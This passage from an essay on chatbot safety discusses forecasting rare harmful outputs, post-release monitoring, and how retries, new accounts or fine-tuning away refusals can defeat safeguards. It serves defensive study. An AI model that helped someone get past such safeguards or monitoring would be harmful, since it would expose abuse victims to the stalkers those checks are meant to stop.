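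Some rare failures are partly predictable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't yet done so. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their requests were about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and they assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as the test requests. The method can therefore warn a company that some wordings of a known kind of abusive request might get a harmful answer, but it can't warn of a new kind of abuse.

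To find new kinds of abuse, the company has to monitor the chatbot itself after release, because victims rarely know that a chatbot was involved and outsiders can't see private conversations. McGlynn and colleagues found that some companies do not actively search for breaches of their own rules. A better system would check a sample of conversations for signs of abuse, accept reports from people who don't use the chatbot, and turn each confirmed failure into several new test requests for later versions.

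Monitoring can also make known failures less dangerous. If a chatbot fails to refuse 1 per cent of the time, a stalker who tries 20 times has an 18 per cent chance of getting help at least once. If the company pauses the conversation for review after three tries, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, though the stalker could open another account or switch to another chatbot.

Reviewers would face the same problem as the safeguard. If the company flagged all 293 people in the earlier example, about two-thirds would be legitimate users, and some would be victims who had described their situation in private. Automatic bans would punish these users, and human review would let a stranger read what they wrote. The company could reduce this harm by flagging repeated attempts about the same person instead of single questions, and by limiting what reviewers see.

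If a developer plans to publish its model's weights, the file should also include tests run without standing instructions or filters, and tests run after someone has tried to train the refusals away, because the developer can't monitor or recall private copies.
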